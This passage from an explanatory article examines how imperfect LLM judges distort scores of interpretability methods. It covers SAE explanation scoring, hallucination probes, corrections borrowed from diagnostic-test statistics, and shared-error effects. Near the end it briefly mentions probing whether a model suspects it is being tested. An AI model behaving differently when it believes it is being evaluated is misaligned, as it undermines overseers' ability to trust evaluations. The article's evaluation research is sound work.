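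Some of the instability in simulation looks like a fault of the set-up. The average score over all the Pythia features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If each feature's score had varied independently, averages over 239 features would agree to within about 0.05, so something common to all the features must have changed. The published prompt also asks the judge for a single number per text, although the paper describes the score as token-level, and a correlation over a few numbers is noisy. A shift common to all the features lowers this version of the ICC without changing their ranking, but the ranking was unstable too. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as two random sets of ten would.

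Detection scores are coarse compared with the differences between features. The judge answers yes or no on ten activating and ten other passages, so one changed answer moves the score by 0.05. The standard deviation across Pythia features is also about 0.05 in every draw, so most features differ by no more than one or two answers. Fuzzing scores on Pythia average between 0.53 and 0.57, barely above guessing, so there is little signal that could stay consistent between draws.

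Researchers often use these scores to compare sparse autoencoder designs, so Van der Ben and colleagues also scored three designs and estimated how much each source contributed to the variance. On Pythia, the draw accounted for 50% of the variance in simulation scores and the design for 2%. For detection scores, the text collection accounted for 60% and the design for 1%. The largest share for design was 15%, for detection on Apertus. These figures come from the appendix, and the main text gives somewhat different ones, including 59% for the draw in simulation. In every case, the four pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variance than the design did.

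The five percentages for each score add up to about 100, so they seem to leave out the variance between features, which would make the 2% a share of what remains. Comparing the combined share of four pipeline choices with that of one design choice also favours the conclusion. On Apertus, the design mattered more for detection than either the explaining model or the paraphrase did. Still, if two papers report different scores for two autoencoders and used different texts, the texts could easily explain the difference.

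All of this concerns reliability, which is whether a measurement repeats. Van der Ben and colleagues say they did not test validity, which is whether it measures the right thing. A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Chen's middle-token rule never uses the explanation, so it would give exactly the same score for any paraphrase and any explaining model. It would be perfectly reliable by the last two rows of the table, even though its scores would contain no information about explanations.

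Poor reliability limits validity. By a standard result in test theory, a score with reliability ρ can't have a correlation above √ρ with any fixed quality of the feature, provided the errors are random. For Pythia detection scores across draws, ρ is 0.18, so the maximum correlation is 0.42. Averaging over k draws raises the reliability to kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). Reaching 0.75, the usual threshold for "good" reliability, would take about 14 draws.

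### Comparing judges with people

Researchers usually defend a judge by comparing it with people. Explanations are meant to help people understand features, so a judge should give an explanation a high score when a person could also have used it. The comparison has a different purpose here than it does for probe labels, since the true activation is known and people aren't needed to check whether a predicted one was right.

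Jin and colleagues had three people repeat the study's procedure on 30 features and compared their results with those of GPT-5 mini, the study's judge. The people and the model made the same prediction on 97.3% of passages, but the scores they gave features had a correlation of only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 depending on the person.

Both figures can be true. Each person made 450 predictions across 30 features, so a disagreement rate of 2.7% is about 12 predictions. With 15 passages per feature, a single different answer shifts a feature's score by almost 0.07. GPT-5 mini's average scores in the main study are mostly around 0.92, which leaves little room for features to differ, so a dozen disagreements are enough to change their order. The 97.3% shows that the model could replace a person for predicting passages. The 0.74 is the relevant figure for judging which features are easier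 to interpret, and with 30 features its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.52 to 0.87.

The design also makes the 0.74 hard to interpret. The annotators wrote their own explanations before making predictions, so a low correlation could mean that they explained a feature differently rather than that GPT-5 mini misjudged it. Jin and colleagues also rescored everything with the larger GPT-5, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94. But agreement between related models is only weak evidence of accuracy, as with the two Claude annotators of hallucinations.

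In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026) report enough counts for a full error table, although for a slightly different task. They looked for features that control personality traits such as extraversion. They turned each candidate feature up and down and collected the language model's answers. A judge, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, then decided whether the answers stayed coherent and shifted in the expected direction. Three psychologists assessed the same 723 candidates and settled their disagreements by discussion. The judge kept 286 candidates, the psychologists kept 138, and both kept 103. The judge therefore kept 183 candidates that the psychologists rejected and rejected 35 that they kept, while both rejected the remaining 402.

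| | Psychologists: valid | Psychologists: not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 103 | 183 |
| Judge: not valid | 35 | 402 |

If we take the psychologists as correct, the judge's sensitivity is 103/138, or 75%, and its specificity is 402/585, or 69%. Its precision, the share of kept candidates that are valid, is 103/286, or 36%. Zhang and colleagues report only the sensitivity and conclude that language models are effective auxiliary tools, as long as people supervise them. That supervision matters a lot, because the psychologists rejected nearly two in three of the candidates the judge kept. The judge agreed with the psychologists on 70% of candidates, but a judge that rejected everything would have agreed on 81%.

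Supporters of model judges can reply that people also disagree with each other, so perfect agreement is too high a standard. In some studies, the model does about as well as a second person would. In Bazarova and colleagues' check on CoQA, GPT-4o matched the human labels about as often as any two annotators matched each other, although those labels excluded answers the annotators disagreed on.

The personality study doesn't pass this test. Before any discussion, the psychologists' agreement was 0.74 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, while Cohen's kappa between the judge and their final verdict was 0.31 (see the table above). The two statistics aren't strictly interchangeable, but the gap is wide. Jin and colleagues don't report how well their annotators' scores correlated with each other, so it is unclear whether 0.74 is a poor result or about as good as the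 task allows.

Another reply is that the written explanation may be unnecessary. Chen cites work by Paulo and Belrose (2026) that evaluates the interpretability of sparse autoencoders without generating explanations. Such a test could, for example, show a reader several passages that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. This would remove variation from the explaining model and its wording, but the result would still depend on the choice of passages and, if the reader is a language model, on the reader. The test would also measure something narrower, because the passages that activate a feature can obviously have something in common even when the written explanation is wrong. Someone who plans to rely on the explanation would still need to have it checked, by a judge or by counterfactual tests that change the text and measure how the feature responds.

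## What judge errors do to a score when they are independent of the method's errors

When a judge and a probe err independently among items with the same true status, the judge's errors make any probe that beats guessing look worse than it is. How much worse depends on the judge's error rates and on how rare the property is. A researcher who knows how often the judge errs can calculate the effect on the probe's score.

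### Apparent sensitivity and specificity

Among the items that the judge labels positive, the share that truly have the property is the judge's positive predictive value, PPV. The probe flags these items at its true sensitivity, Se_T. The others are the judge's false alarms, and the probe flags them as often as it flags any negative item, which is 1 − Sp_T. This gives

P(T=1 | R=1) = PPV · Se_T + (1 − PPV)(1 − Sp_T)

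The same argument for the items that the judge labels negative, with NPV for its negative predictive value, gives

P(T=0 | R=0) = NPV · Sp_T + (1 − NPV)(1 − Se_T)

The formulas depend on independence because they use one value of Se_T for all truly positive items and one value of Sp_T for all truly negative items, whether or not the judge labeled them correctly.

Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, calls these two quantities the apparent sensitivity and specificity. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, prefer "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement", to avoid confusion with the true sensitivity and specificity.

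Suppose a probe is perfect, its judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 50 of 1,000 items have the property. The judge labels 45 of those 50 items as positive, along with 95 of the other 950. The probe flags only the 50 true positives, so it flags 45 of the judge's 140 positives, and its apparent sensitivity is 32%. It leaves 855 of the judge's 860 negatives unflagged, so its apparent specificity is 99.4%. A reader would conclude that the probe misses about two-thirds of the positives, but all 95 apparent misses are the judge's false positives.

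For a perfect probe, the apparent sensitivity is simply the judge's PPV and the apparent specificity is its NPV. With π for prevalence,

PPV = π · Se_R / (π · Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R))

NPV = (1 − π) · Sp_R / ((1 − π) · Sp_R + π(1 − Se_R))

The table applies these to the same judge at four prevalences.

| Prevalence | Apparent sensitivity of a perfect probe | Apparent specificity of a perfect probe |
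|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 90% |
| 20% | 69% | 97.3% |
| 5% | 32% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 8% | 99.9% |

Judge errors distort scores most when the property is rare, because false alarms come from the negatives. At 1% prevalence there are 99 negatives for every positive, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false positives than true positives. When nearly every item has the property, the judge's misses can outnumber the true negatives, and the method's apparent specificity drops sharply.

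When the reference is imperfect, measured sensitivity and specificity depend on prevalence, as Staquet, Rozencweig and colleagues (1981) pointed out. Researchers like these measures partly because they don't depend on prevalence when the reference is perfect. With an imperfect one, a probe could have the same true sensitivity and specificity on two test sets and appear far more sensitive on the one where the property is common.

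Small error rates can matter too. McHugh and colleagues simulated a test on 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, then changed 5% of the reference labels at random. Sensitivity fell from 97.0% to 92.9%, and specificity from 85.0% to 79.4%. The formulas give 92.9% and 80.9%, which match the simulation up to sampling noise. McHugh and colleagues also calculate that a perfect test would almost certainly fail a regulator's requirement of 99% sensitivity if the reference had a 5% error rate.

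### A ceiling on the AUC

Most papers on probes report an AUC, so it helps to have a formula for that as well. With a judge in place of the truth, the AUC becomes the probability that a random item labelled positive outscores a random item labelled negative. Let A be the true AUC. There are four possible kinds of pair:

| True status of the two items | Probability of this pair | Chance that the item labelled positive scores higher |
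|---|---|---|
| Both labels correct | PPV · NPV | A |
| Both items truly positive | PPV · (1 − NPV) | 1/2 |
| Both items truly negative | (1 − PPV) · NPV | 1/2 |
| Both labels wrong | (1 − PPV)(1 − NPV) | 1 − A |

Multiplying across each row and adding up gives

observed AUC = 1/2 + (PPV + NPV − 1)(A − 1/2)

*Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) proves an equivalent formula. It requires slightly more than independence between verdicts, because the judge's errors must be unrelated to the probe's scores themselves, not only to which side of a threshold each score falls on.

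Since A can't exceed 1, the observed AUC can't exceed (PPV + NPV)/2, the average of the two percentages in each row of the prevalence table. For a judge that is right 90% of the time, this limit is 0.90 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.83 at 20%, 0.66 at 5% and 0.54 at 1%. At 5% prevalence, a probe with a true AUC of about 0.94 has an observed AUC of 0.64, which people would normally take as a sign of a poor probe.

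The type of error matters more than the judge's overall accuracy. In Fujikawa and Sato's study, the judge, GPT-5 mini, missed 0.5% of incorrect answers on TruthfulQA and wrongly flagged 8.5% of correct ones. If 5% of answers are incorrect, those error rates limit a method's score to at most 0.69. Swapping the two rates would raise that limit to 0.95.

A score above the ceiling suggests that something in the calculation is wrong. Suppose a fifth of the entities in Obeso and colleagues' main test set were invented. Claude's error rates from the test with planted errors would then give its labels a PPV of 61% and an NPV of 100%, so the ceiling would be 0.81. But their linear probe scored 0.87, and the probe with adapters scored 0.90.

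Inventions may have been more common than that. The ceiling rises to 0.90 once about 39% of the entities are invented. Claude may also have raised fewer false alarms on Llama's answers than on the rewritten Wikipedia passages, although the obscurity of those answers suggests otherwise. Or the probes may make some of the same mistakes as Claude because they learned from its labels. We can't tell from the AUC alone which of these explanations is right.

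McHugh and colleagues also looked for the effect in a real trial of a blood test for sepsis, in which a panel of three experts diagnosed 447 patients. The AUC was 0.887 among the 290 patients on whom the panel and the hospital's own doctors all agreed, and 0.818 among all 447. When the researchers changed about 7.5% of the labels in the agreed group, to match the panel's estimated error rate, the AUC fell to 0.815. Label noise alone could account for the difference. But patients the experts disagree on are probably harder for the blood test too, so some of the drop may come from the test's own errors.

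### Working backwards from known error rates

If judge errors lower a score by a predictable amount, a researcher should be able to correct the score. Walter and Irwig explain that this involves five unknowns, which are the prevalence and the sensitivity and specificity of both the judge and the probe. A table that cross-classifies the probe's verdicts with the judge's labels provides only three independent numbers, so two of the unknowns have to come from elsewhere, most obviously the judge's sensitivity and specificity.

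To find the probe's sensitivity, start with two quantities that the researcher can observe:

P(T=1) = π · Se_T + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_T)

P(T=1, R=0) = π(1 − Se_R) · Se_T + (1 − π) · Sp_R · (1 − Sp_T)

The second equation uses independence, because it multiplies the two labellers' error rates. Multiplying the first equation by Sp_R and subtracting the second removes the unknown Sp_T:

Sp_R · P(T=1) − P(T=1, R=0) = π · Se_T · (Se_R + Sp_R − 1)

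The bracket on the right is the judge's Youden index, J_R. The prevalence is still unknown, but the share of items that the judge labels positive is P(R=1) = π · Se_R + (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R), which rearranges to P(R=1) + Sp_R − 1 = π · J_R. Dividing one result by the other gives

Se_T = [Sp_R · P(T=1) − P(T=1, R=0)] / [P(R=1) + Sp_R − 1]

The same steps for negative verdicts give

Sp_T = [Se_R · P(T=0) − P(T=0, R=1)] / [Se_R − P(R=1)]

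Gart and Buck published this correction in 1966, in a paper on screening tests, and Staquet and colleagues published it again in 1981. Walter and Irwig found the two versions identical. Sherwin later rederived the formulas and reached the same conclusion.

In the example with the perfect probe, P(T=1) is 0.05, P(T=1, R=0) is 0.005 and P(R=1) is 0.14. The corrected sensitivity is (0.9 × 0.05 − 0.005)/(0.14 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.04/0.04, or 100%. The corrected specificity is (0.9 × 0.95 − 0.095)/(0.9 − 0.14) = 0.76/0.76, also 100%. The correction recovers the true sensitivity from an apparent 32%.

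### How fragile the correction is

The sensitivity formula divides by 0.04 here, so a small error in that number changes the result a lot. Suppose the judge's specificity is 90%. If the researcher believes it is 91%, the corrected sensitivity drops from 100% to 81%, and if the researcher believes it is 89%, the corrected sensitivity rises to 132%. Measuring a specificity of 90% to within one percentage point takes about 3,500 known negative items, and the checks reported in probe papers use far fewer.

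Chance has a similar effect even when the researcher knows the judge's error rates exactly. The number of false alarms from this judge among 950 negatives has a standard deviation of about nine. If the judge raised 105 false alarms instead of the expected 95, the corrected sensitivity would be 80%, and if it raised 85, the corrected sensitivity would be 133%. The corrected specificity would be exactly 100% in both cases, because extra or missing false alarms change its numerator and denominator by the same amount.

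In *On determining the sensitivity and specificity of a new diagnostic test*, Habibzadeh calculates the standard errors for a milder case, where prevalence is 20% and the reference test has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%. The new test appears to have a sensitivity of 71%, which the correction raises to 95%, with a confidence interval from 77% to 100%. A direct comparison with a perfect reference would have given an interval from 90% to 100% with fewer patients. The variance of the corrected estimate is more than thirteen times that of the direct comparison.

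The formulas can also produce impossible probabilities. For the estimated prevalence to lie between 0 and 1, the share of items labelled positive must lie between the judge's false-alarm rate and its sensitivity. In one of Fujikawa and Sato's LongFact test sets, GPT-5 mini labelled only 5.1% of answers as hallucinated, which is below its false-alarm rate on TruthfulQA. If its TruthfulQA rates applied to this set, the estimated prevalence would be about −4%.

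One of Sherwin's worked examples is a milder case. A reference with 75% sensitivity and 90% specificity labels 50 of 110 patients as sick, and the new test agrees with it on 38 of those and on 48 of the other 60. Sherwin reports a corrected specificity of 1.00, but the formula gives 1.015.

### A simulation of the corrections

*Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) compared the Staquet correction with Brenner's 1996 formula and with no correction. It used simulated studies of 50 to 1,000 patients, with 200 random samples at each size. Three scenarios had conditionally independent errors and a prevalence of 30%. The last column follows from the formula for apparent sensitivity.

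| Scenario | Reference (sensitivity / specificity) | New test (sensitivity / specificity) | Apparent sensitivity of new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reference | 90% / 90% | 80% / 70% | 70% |
| Better new test | 80% / 70% | 90% / 90% | 53% |
| Equal accuracy | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 74% |

The Staquet correction recovered the true values in all three scenarios. When the new test was better than its reference, the correction slightly overestimated sensitivity in small samples, so the researchers recommend more than 200 patients in that case. These results are encouraging for interpretability, where a good probe may well be more accurate than its judge. Scoring such a probe against the judge's labels can make it look much worse than it is, and the correction can reveal this.

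The researchers then varied the prevalence from 0 to 100% in the scenario with the better reference. The correction was accurate over most of the range but could give impossible results below 10% and above 90%. At prevalences of 1% and 2%, the average estimated sensitivity was in the trillions, almost certainly because in a few samples the denominator should have been zero but rounding error made it a tiny number instead. The correction failed in a similar way at a prevalence of 30% in some samples of 50 and 80 patients, so a moderate prevalence does not always prevent the problem.

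The Brenner formula did worse than no correction. Sherwin has a convincing explanation. Brenner's equations calculate apparent accuracy from true accuracy and were never meant as a correction, and Umemneku Chikere and colleagues may have used them in the wrong direction. Their printed formula for sensitivity has exactly the form of the apparent-sensitivity formula, with the already distorted values in place of the true ones. This applies the distortion twice. In the example with the perfect probe, it would turn the apparent sensitivity of 32% into 19%.

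The same pattern appeared in real data from a study of 261 HIV patients, where the reference for a cell test was a biopsy with a sensitivity of 74% and a specificity of 91%. The cell test had an apparent sensitivity of 65%, which the Staquet correction raised to 89% and the Brenner formula lowered to 50%. A doctor could reach opposite conclusions about the test depending on the formula used.

Correcting data on children's teeth gave impossible results. Dentists checking by eye, with a sensitivity of about 80%, found early decay in 92% of teeth. At that sensitivity, they could find decay in more than 80% of teeth only by raising false alarms on healthy ones, so the estimated prevalence was 120%. The correction reduced one fluorescence device's specificity from 81% to 4%. For deeper decay, which the dentists found in about 5% of teeth, the corrected sensitivities of two devices were 104% and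 109%.

All the corrections performed poorly when the errors were positively correlated. In one scenario, the new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the reference had 90% for both, and the covariance between their results was 0.05 among both sick and healthy patients. At a prevalence of 30%, the apparent sensitivity is 82%, close to the truth, because the shared errors offset the loss that the reference's errors would otherwise cause. The Staquet correction still adjusts for that loss and gives a sensitivity of 101%.

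Neither an impossible result nor a plausible one shows whether the errors are independent. The simulations produced impossible results even when the errors were independent. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues suggest using latent class models where the simple correction fails. Their 2019 review mentions a method by Emerson and others that gives upper and lower bounds on accuracy instead of a single estimate.

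### When a ranking survives

Many researchers only want to know which of two probes is better, and they may not need a correction for this, because the expected AUC against the judge's labels is a linear function of the true AUC. When both probes are scored on the same items against the same labels, PPV and NPV are the same for both, so the same line applies to both. As long as the judge does better than chance, the line slopes upward, and the probe with the higher true AUC also has the higher expected AUC against the judge's labels.

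Adding the formulas for apparent sensitivity and specificity shows that Youden's index behaves in the same way:

apparent J_T = (PPV + NPV − 1) · J_T

Balanced accuracy equals (1 + J)/2, so it also keeps methods in the same order. Menon and colleagues prove that, among weighted sums of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, only those with equal weights have a straight-line relationship between their values on noisy and true labels for every pattern of label noise.

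Independent judge errors preserve the ranking of methods but shrink the differences between their scores. With a 90% accurate judge and a prevalence of 5%, PPV + NPV − 1 is 0.32, so a true difference of 0.10 in AUC appears as 0.03. In a small test set, chance could easily reverse a difference of that size.

Apparent sensitivity alone can rank two probes in the wrong order. With the same judge and prevalence, a probe with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has an apparent sensitivity of 32%. A worse probe, with 80% for both, has an apparent sensitivity of 39%. It scores higher because it flags more negatives, some of which the judge also mislabeled as positive.

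Ranking methods by accuracy against the judge's labels gives the correct order if the judge is equally likely to mislabel a positive and a negative item, but the order can change if the two error rates differ. Suppose 20% of items are positive, and the judge catches every positive but wrongly flags 15.8% of negatives. A probe with 70% sensitivity and 97% specificity is 91.6% accurate, and one with 95% sensitivity and 89% specificity is 90.2% accurate. Against the judge's labels, the first scores 79.7% and the second 80.3%, so the less accurate probe ranks higher.

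Results from different test sets are not comparable, even by AUC. With a 90% accurate judge, a probe with a true AUC of 0.95 would score 0.64 on a set with 5% prevalence, while a probe with a true AUC of 0.70 would score 0.66 on a balanced set. A reader comparing these scores across two papers would think the worse probe was better.

A ranking can also fail if the judge's accuracy depends on the method. This is unlikely for probe labels, because the judge usually labels the items without seeing any probe's output. But a judge that grades written explanations reads each method's own text, and it may find one style more persuasive than another. If a share q of a method's explanations is correct, the judge approves a share

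1 − Sp_R + J_R · q

When J_R and Sp_R are the same for two methods, the difference between their approval rates is J_R times the true difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes this point about comparing two versions of a product, and warns that the difference can change sign when the judge is more accurate on one version than on the other. For example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity approves 66% of the explanations from a method that is right 70% of the time. The judge approves 68% from a method that is right 60% of the time if that method's wrong explanations are fluent enough to lower the judge's specificity to 65%. More test items would make both approval rates more precise but would not correct the ranking.

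There is evidence that judges vary in this way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, because judge and model often give the same wrong answer. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a proof that judge bias can change a ranking even when the judge is highly accurate.

A judge's error rate may also depend on the item, since a judge can be reliable on plain cases and erratic on borderline ones. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) shows that the guarantee for balanced accuracy then fails in general. Under certain conditions on the errors, maximising AUC against the noisy labels still leads to the best true AUC. This is useful for training a probe, but it doesn't guarantee that the noisy labels will rank any two imperfect probes in the same order as the true labels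 would.

In simulations with 800 labelled examples, *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) compared measures for choosing a judge to rank models. Choosing by balanced accuracy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 68% for plain accuracy and 62% for F1, which combines precision and recall. This makes sense for approval rates, because balanced accuracy is a rescaling of the judge's Youden index, which determines how much of a true difference remains.

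For probes, the advice needs a qualification. What remains of a difference in AUC is PPV + NPV − 1, which equals

J_R · π(1 − π) / (P(R=1) · P(R=0))

so two judges with the same Youden index can differ widely. GPT-5 mini and its imaginary counterpart with the error rates swapped both have an index of 0.91. At 5% prevalence, GPT-5 mini would preserve 38% of a true difference in AUC, and its counterpart would preserve 90%. For a rare property, a researcher who can choose between them should take the judge with fewer false alarms, even though it misses more.

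## Errors the judge shares with the method under test

When a judge and a probe err independently, the judge's mistakes lower the probe's score. But when they tend to make the same mistakes, some of the probe's wrong answers count as correct, which raises the score. With enough shared mistakes, the score exceeds the probe's true accuracy, and a researcher who has only the judge's labels can't detect this.

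### Two covariance terms

The formulas for apparent accuracy need one extra term for each true class. A covariance measures how much more often two things happen together than they would if they were unrelated. Between judge and probe, the covariances among true positives and among true negatives are

c₁ = P(T=1, R=1 | D=1) − Se_T · Se_R

c₀ = P(T=1, R=1 | D=0) − (1 − Sp_T)(1 − Sp_R)

If c₁ is positive, judge and probe tend to miss the same inventions. If c₀ is positive, they tend to wrongly flag the same real entities. *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test* writes out the probabilities of all four combinations of two tests' results with these terms. The apparent sensitivity and specificity follow from them:

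P(T=1 | R=1) = PPV · Se_T + (1 − PPV)(1 − Sp_T) + C / P(R=1)

P(T=0 | R=0) = NPV · Sp_T + (1 − NPV)(1 − Se_T) + C / P(R=0)

where C = π · c₁ + (1 − π) · c₀.

In the hypothetical set of 1,000 entities with heavily shared errors, c₁ is 0.07 and c₀ is 0.065, so C is 0.066. The judge labels 26% of the entities as invented, so the extra term raises the apparent sensitivity from 58% to 84% and the apparent specificity from 88% to 97%. The true values are 80% and 90%, so the probe looks better than it is on both measures.

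Independent judge errors reduce the apparent sensitivity by (1 − PPV) · J_T, where J_T is the probe's Youden index. Shared errors more than make up for this loss when

C > (1 − π)(1 − Sp_R) · J_T

The right-hand side is 0.056 in the example. If judge and probe share only false alarms, the condition means that the probe flags the judge's false alarms more often than it flags real inventions. The corresponding threshold for specificity is π(1 − Se_R) · J_T, or 0.014. When a property is fairly rare, very little sharing is enough to overstate a probe's specificity.

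Correcting the score for the judge's known error rates makes this worse. With shared errors, Staquet and colleagues' formula gives Se_T + C/(π · J_R) instead of Se_T. In the example this comes to 121%, an impossible value that a researcher would notice. If both covariances were only 0.01, the formula would give a believable 86%. The error also grows as the property becomes rarer, which explains why Umemneku Chikere and colleagues found the corrected values changed with prevalence once the errors were correlated.

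The two covariances bring the number of unknowns to seven, but a table of judge labels against probe verdicts still provides only three independent numbers. Knowing the judge's sensitivity and specificity is therefore no longer enough.

Errors in the reference can also raise or lower a test's measured AUC. In simulations from *Estimating diagnostic test accuracy using a "fuzzy gold standard"* (Phelps and Hutson, 1995), tests appeared less accurate than they were when their errors were independent of the reference's, and could appear more accurate when the errors were dependent.

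Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second probe has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and its errors are independent of the judge's. Its sensitivity is higher than the first probe's and its specificity is the same, but when scored against the judge it appears to have a sensitivity of 65% and a specificity of 88%, compared with 84% and 97% for the first probe. Menten and Lesaffre (2015) simulated such comparisons in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*. The difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors correlated strongly with the reference's and the other's did not. This could realistically happen in probe papers, which often compare a probe trained on the judge's labels with methods that need no training.

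### Typhoid and the blood test

A worked example from medicine isolates the effect of shared misses. The usual reference test for typhoid fever is a blood culture, which tries to grow the bacteria from a patient's blood. It gives almost no false positives but misses about half of all cases. In *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, Storey, Huang and colleagues (2015) calculated how accurate a new test would appear when compared with blood culture. They assumed that 20% of patients have typhoid and that the new test is truly 80% sensitive and 90% specific.

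Of 1,000 patients, 200 are sick, and the culture finds 100 of them. If the errors are independent, the new test catches 80 of the 100 that the culture finds and 80 of the 100 that it misses. The new test's apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. Its apparent specificity is only 82.2%, because the 80 sick patients it catches that the culture missed are counted as false positives.

Now let the two results have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick. The covariance is the correlation times the two standard deviations:

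c₁ = 0.4 × √(0.8 × 0.2) × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.08

The apparent sensitivity rises by 0.2 × 0.08/0.1, or 16 points, to 96%. The new test still catches 160 of the 200 sick patients, but now 96 of them are among those the culture found and 64 among those it missed. Patients with few bacteria in their blood could produce this pattern, since both tests are more likely to miss them. The apparent specificity also rises slightly, to 84.0%. At a correlation of 0.5, the highest possible with these sensitivities, the apparent sensitivity would be 100%.

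Real studies can't rule out shared errors. Storey and colleagues pooled 16 comparisons of blood culture with PCR, a method that detects the bacteria's genetic material, and found a sensitivity of 96%. Most of these PCR tests also used blood. The true sensitivity could be that high, or PCR could miss many of the same patients that culture misses.

Storey and colleagues also tried a reference with 85% sensitivity and specificity. Measured against it, the new test appears 51% sensitive if the errors are independent, 67% if they have a correlation of 0.4 in both classes, and 79% if the correlation is 0.7. The last figure nearly equals the true sensitivity, but only because two distortions cancel out. The apparent specificity in that case is 98%, well above the true 90%.

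### Food questionnaires checked against food diaries

Researchers who study diet and disease have dealt with shared errors for decades. In large studies, people fill in a questionnaire about what they usually eat. To check its accuracy, researchers ask a smaller group to also keep a food record or recall everything they ate in the past 24 hours. These reports are more detailed, but they still depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, so someone who leaves snacks off the questionnaire may well leave them out of the detailed report too.

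The aim is to estimate how much the questionnaire's errors weaken an apparent link between diet and disease. If Q is the questionnaire's figure for a nutrient and X is the true intake, the attenuation factor is

λ = Cov(Q, X) / Var(Q)

With a λ of 0.5, a true effect appears half as large as it is. Researchers can't observe X, so they use the food record F instead. If F equals X plus an error e, the estimate becomes

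Cov(Q, F) / Var(Q) = λ + Cov(Q, e) / Var(Q)

The last term is zero if the record's errors are unrelated to the questionnaire, however large those errors are. With yes-or-no labels, by contrast, even independent errors lower the score. But if the same people underreport in both the record and the questionnaire, the last term is positive and the questionnaire looks better than it is.

Wacholder, Armstrong and Hartge described imperfect references of this kind in 1993 and called them alloyed gold standards. Spiegelman, Schneeweiss and McDermott (1997), in *Measurement Error Correction for Logistic Regression Models with an "Alloyed Gold Standard"*, proved that the usual correction has no bias if the two instruments' errors are uncorrelated. They also showed how to estimate the correlation using a third measurement whose errors are unrelated to those of the other two. For vitamins A and E, this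 third measurement was the level of a related substance in the blood, according to *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*. In the 1997 paper's examples, the correlations tended to be small, and allowing for them changed the estimated disease risks only slightly.

Kipnis, Midthune and colleagues (2001), in *Empirical evidence of correlated biases in dietary assessment instruments and its implications*, analysed data on 160 women in Cambridge, England, including measurements of nitrogen in their urine. Most of the nitrogen people consume is in protein, and most of it leaves the body in urine, so these measurements indicate protein intake without relying on memory. The data best fitted a model in which each person had correlated biases on the questionnaire and the food record. The model implied that the questionnaire weakened a nutrient's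 apparent effect 51% more than the standard approach suggested, and that a study would have to be 2.3 times as large as that approach suggested to detect the effect. The two figures are consistent, since the required sample size grows with the square of the attenuation, and 1.51² is about 2.3.

These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different nutrients and different third measurements. The blood levels that Spiegelman and colleagues used may also be less independent than they seem. The Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program's *Validation Using Imperfect Reference Instruments* points out that self-reports and such blood levels can both depend on body mass index or smoking, which would correlate their errors. Researchers needed a third measurement of a different kind to find the problem, because errors shared by the questionnaire and the food record only make the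 two agree better.

### How judge and method come to share errors

The most obvious way for a probe to acquire the judge's errors is by training on the judge's labels, but it can learn those errors only if something in the activations predicts them. If Claude mislabelled entities at random, a probe with enough training data would not learn the mistakes. But Claude sometimes labels a true but obscure statement as hallucinated because it finds no evidence for it, and Obeso and colleagues cite earlier research that found directions in a model's activations that track whether the model knows an entity. Their probe could therefore learn that unfamiliar names tend to get the "hallucinated" label, and flag the county surveyor for the same reason as Claude.

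Obeso and colleagues also report that a probe trained on one model's answers usually loses only 0.02 to 0.04 in AUC when they test it on another model's. They take this as a sign that the probes detect general features of factuality. But the labels for all five models came from the same pipeline, so a probe that had partly learned Claude's labelling tendencies would transfer just as well.

A judge from the same model family as the model under study can share its factual errors. Suppose Llama's training text repeats a wrong date for a battle. Llama then gives that date as confidently as a correct one, so its activations contain little that a probe could use to detect the error. If the judge is another Llama model without web search, it has probably learned the same date and labels it correct. The probe and the judge both miss the error, which adds to c₁.

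The judge and the method may also rely on the same surface cue. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested model judges on answers to questions from a Reddit forum. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human ratings 68.1% of the time, and no judge was significantly more or less accurate than that. A probe could easily pick up the same difference in style. The judge and the probe would then make the same mistake on polished answers that are wrong.

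Even without any such link, the judge and the probe can make correlated errors because some items are harder for both. Suppose 80% of real entities are well known and 20% are obscure. The judge and the probe each wrongly flag 5% of the well-known entities and 30% of the obscure ones, and their errors are independent within each group. Both then have an overall false-alarm rate of 10%, but the probe flags 20% of the judge's false alarms, twice what independence would predict, because so many of them are obscure. The covariance c₀ is 0.01 overall but zero within each group, so splitting a test set by difficulty can remove this kind of dependence, provided the researcher knows what makes an item hard.

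Finally, the judge may see the method's output before deciding. Storey and colleagues graded typhoid studies with QUADAS-2, a checklist for research on diagnostic tests, which counts a study as being at high risk of bias if the people reading the reference test knew the new test's result. Judges that label text for probes normally don't see the probe's output, but a judge that grades an activation reader's description has to see the description. If the description is that a model suspects it is being tested, and the transcript looks like a test, the judge may approve the description because it is plausible, whether or not it is true of the model. For such methods, researchers could get the judge's own answer before showing it the description, then compare the two.

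### How often models err alike

There is now a good deal of evidence that language models make similar mistakes, but most of it doesn't compare a judge with a probe.

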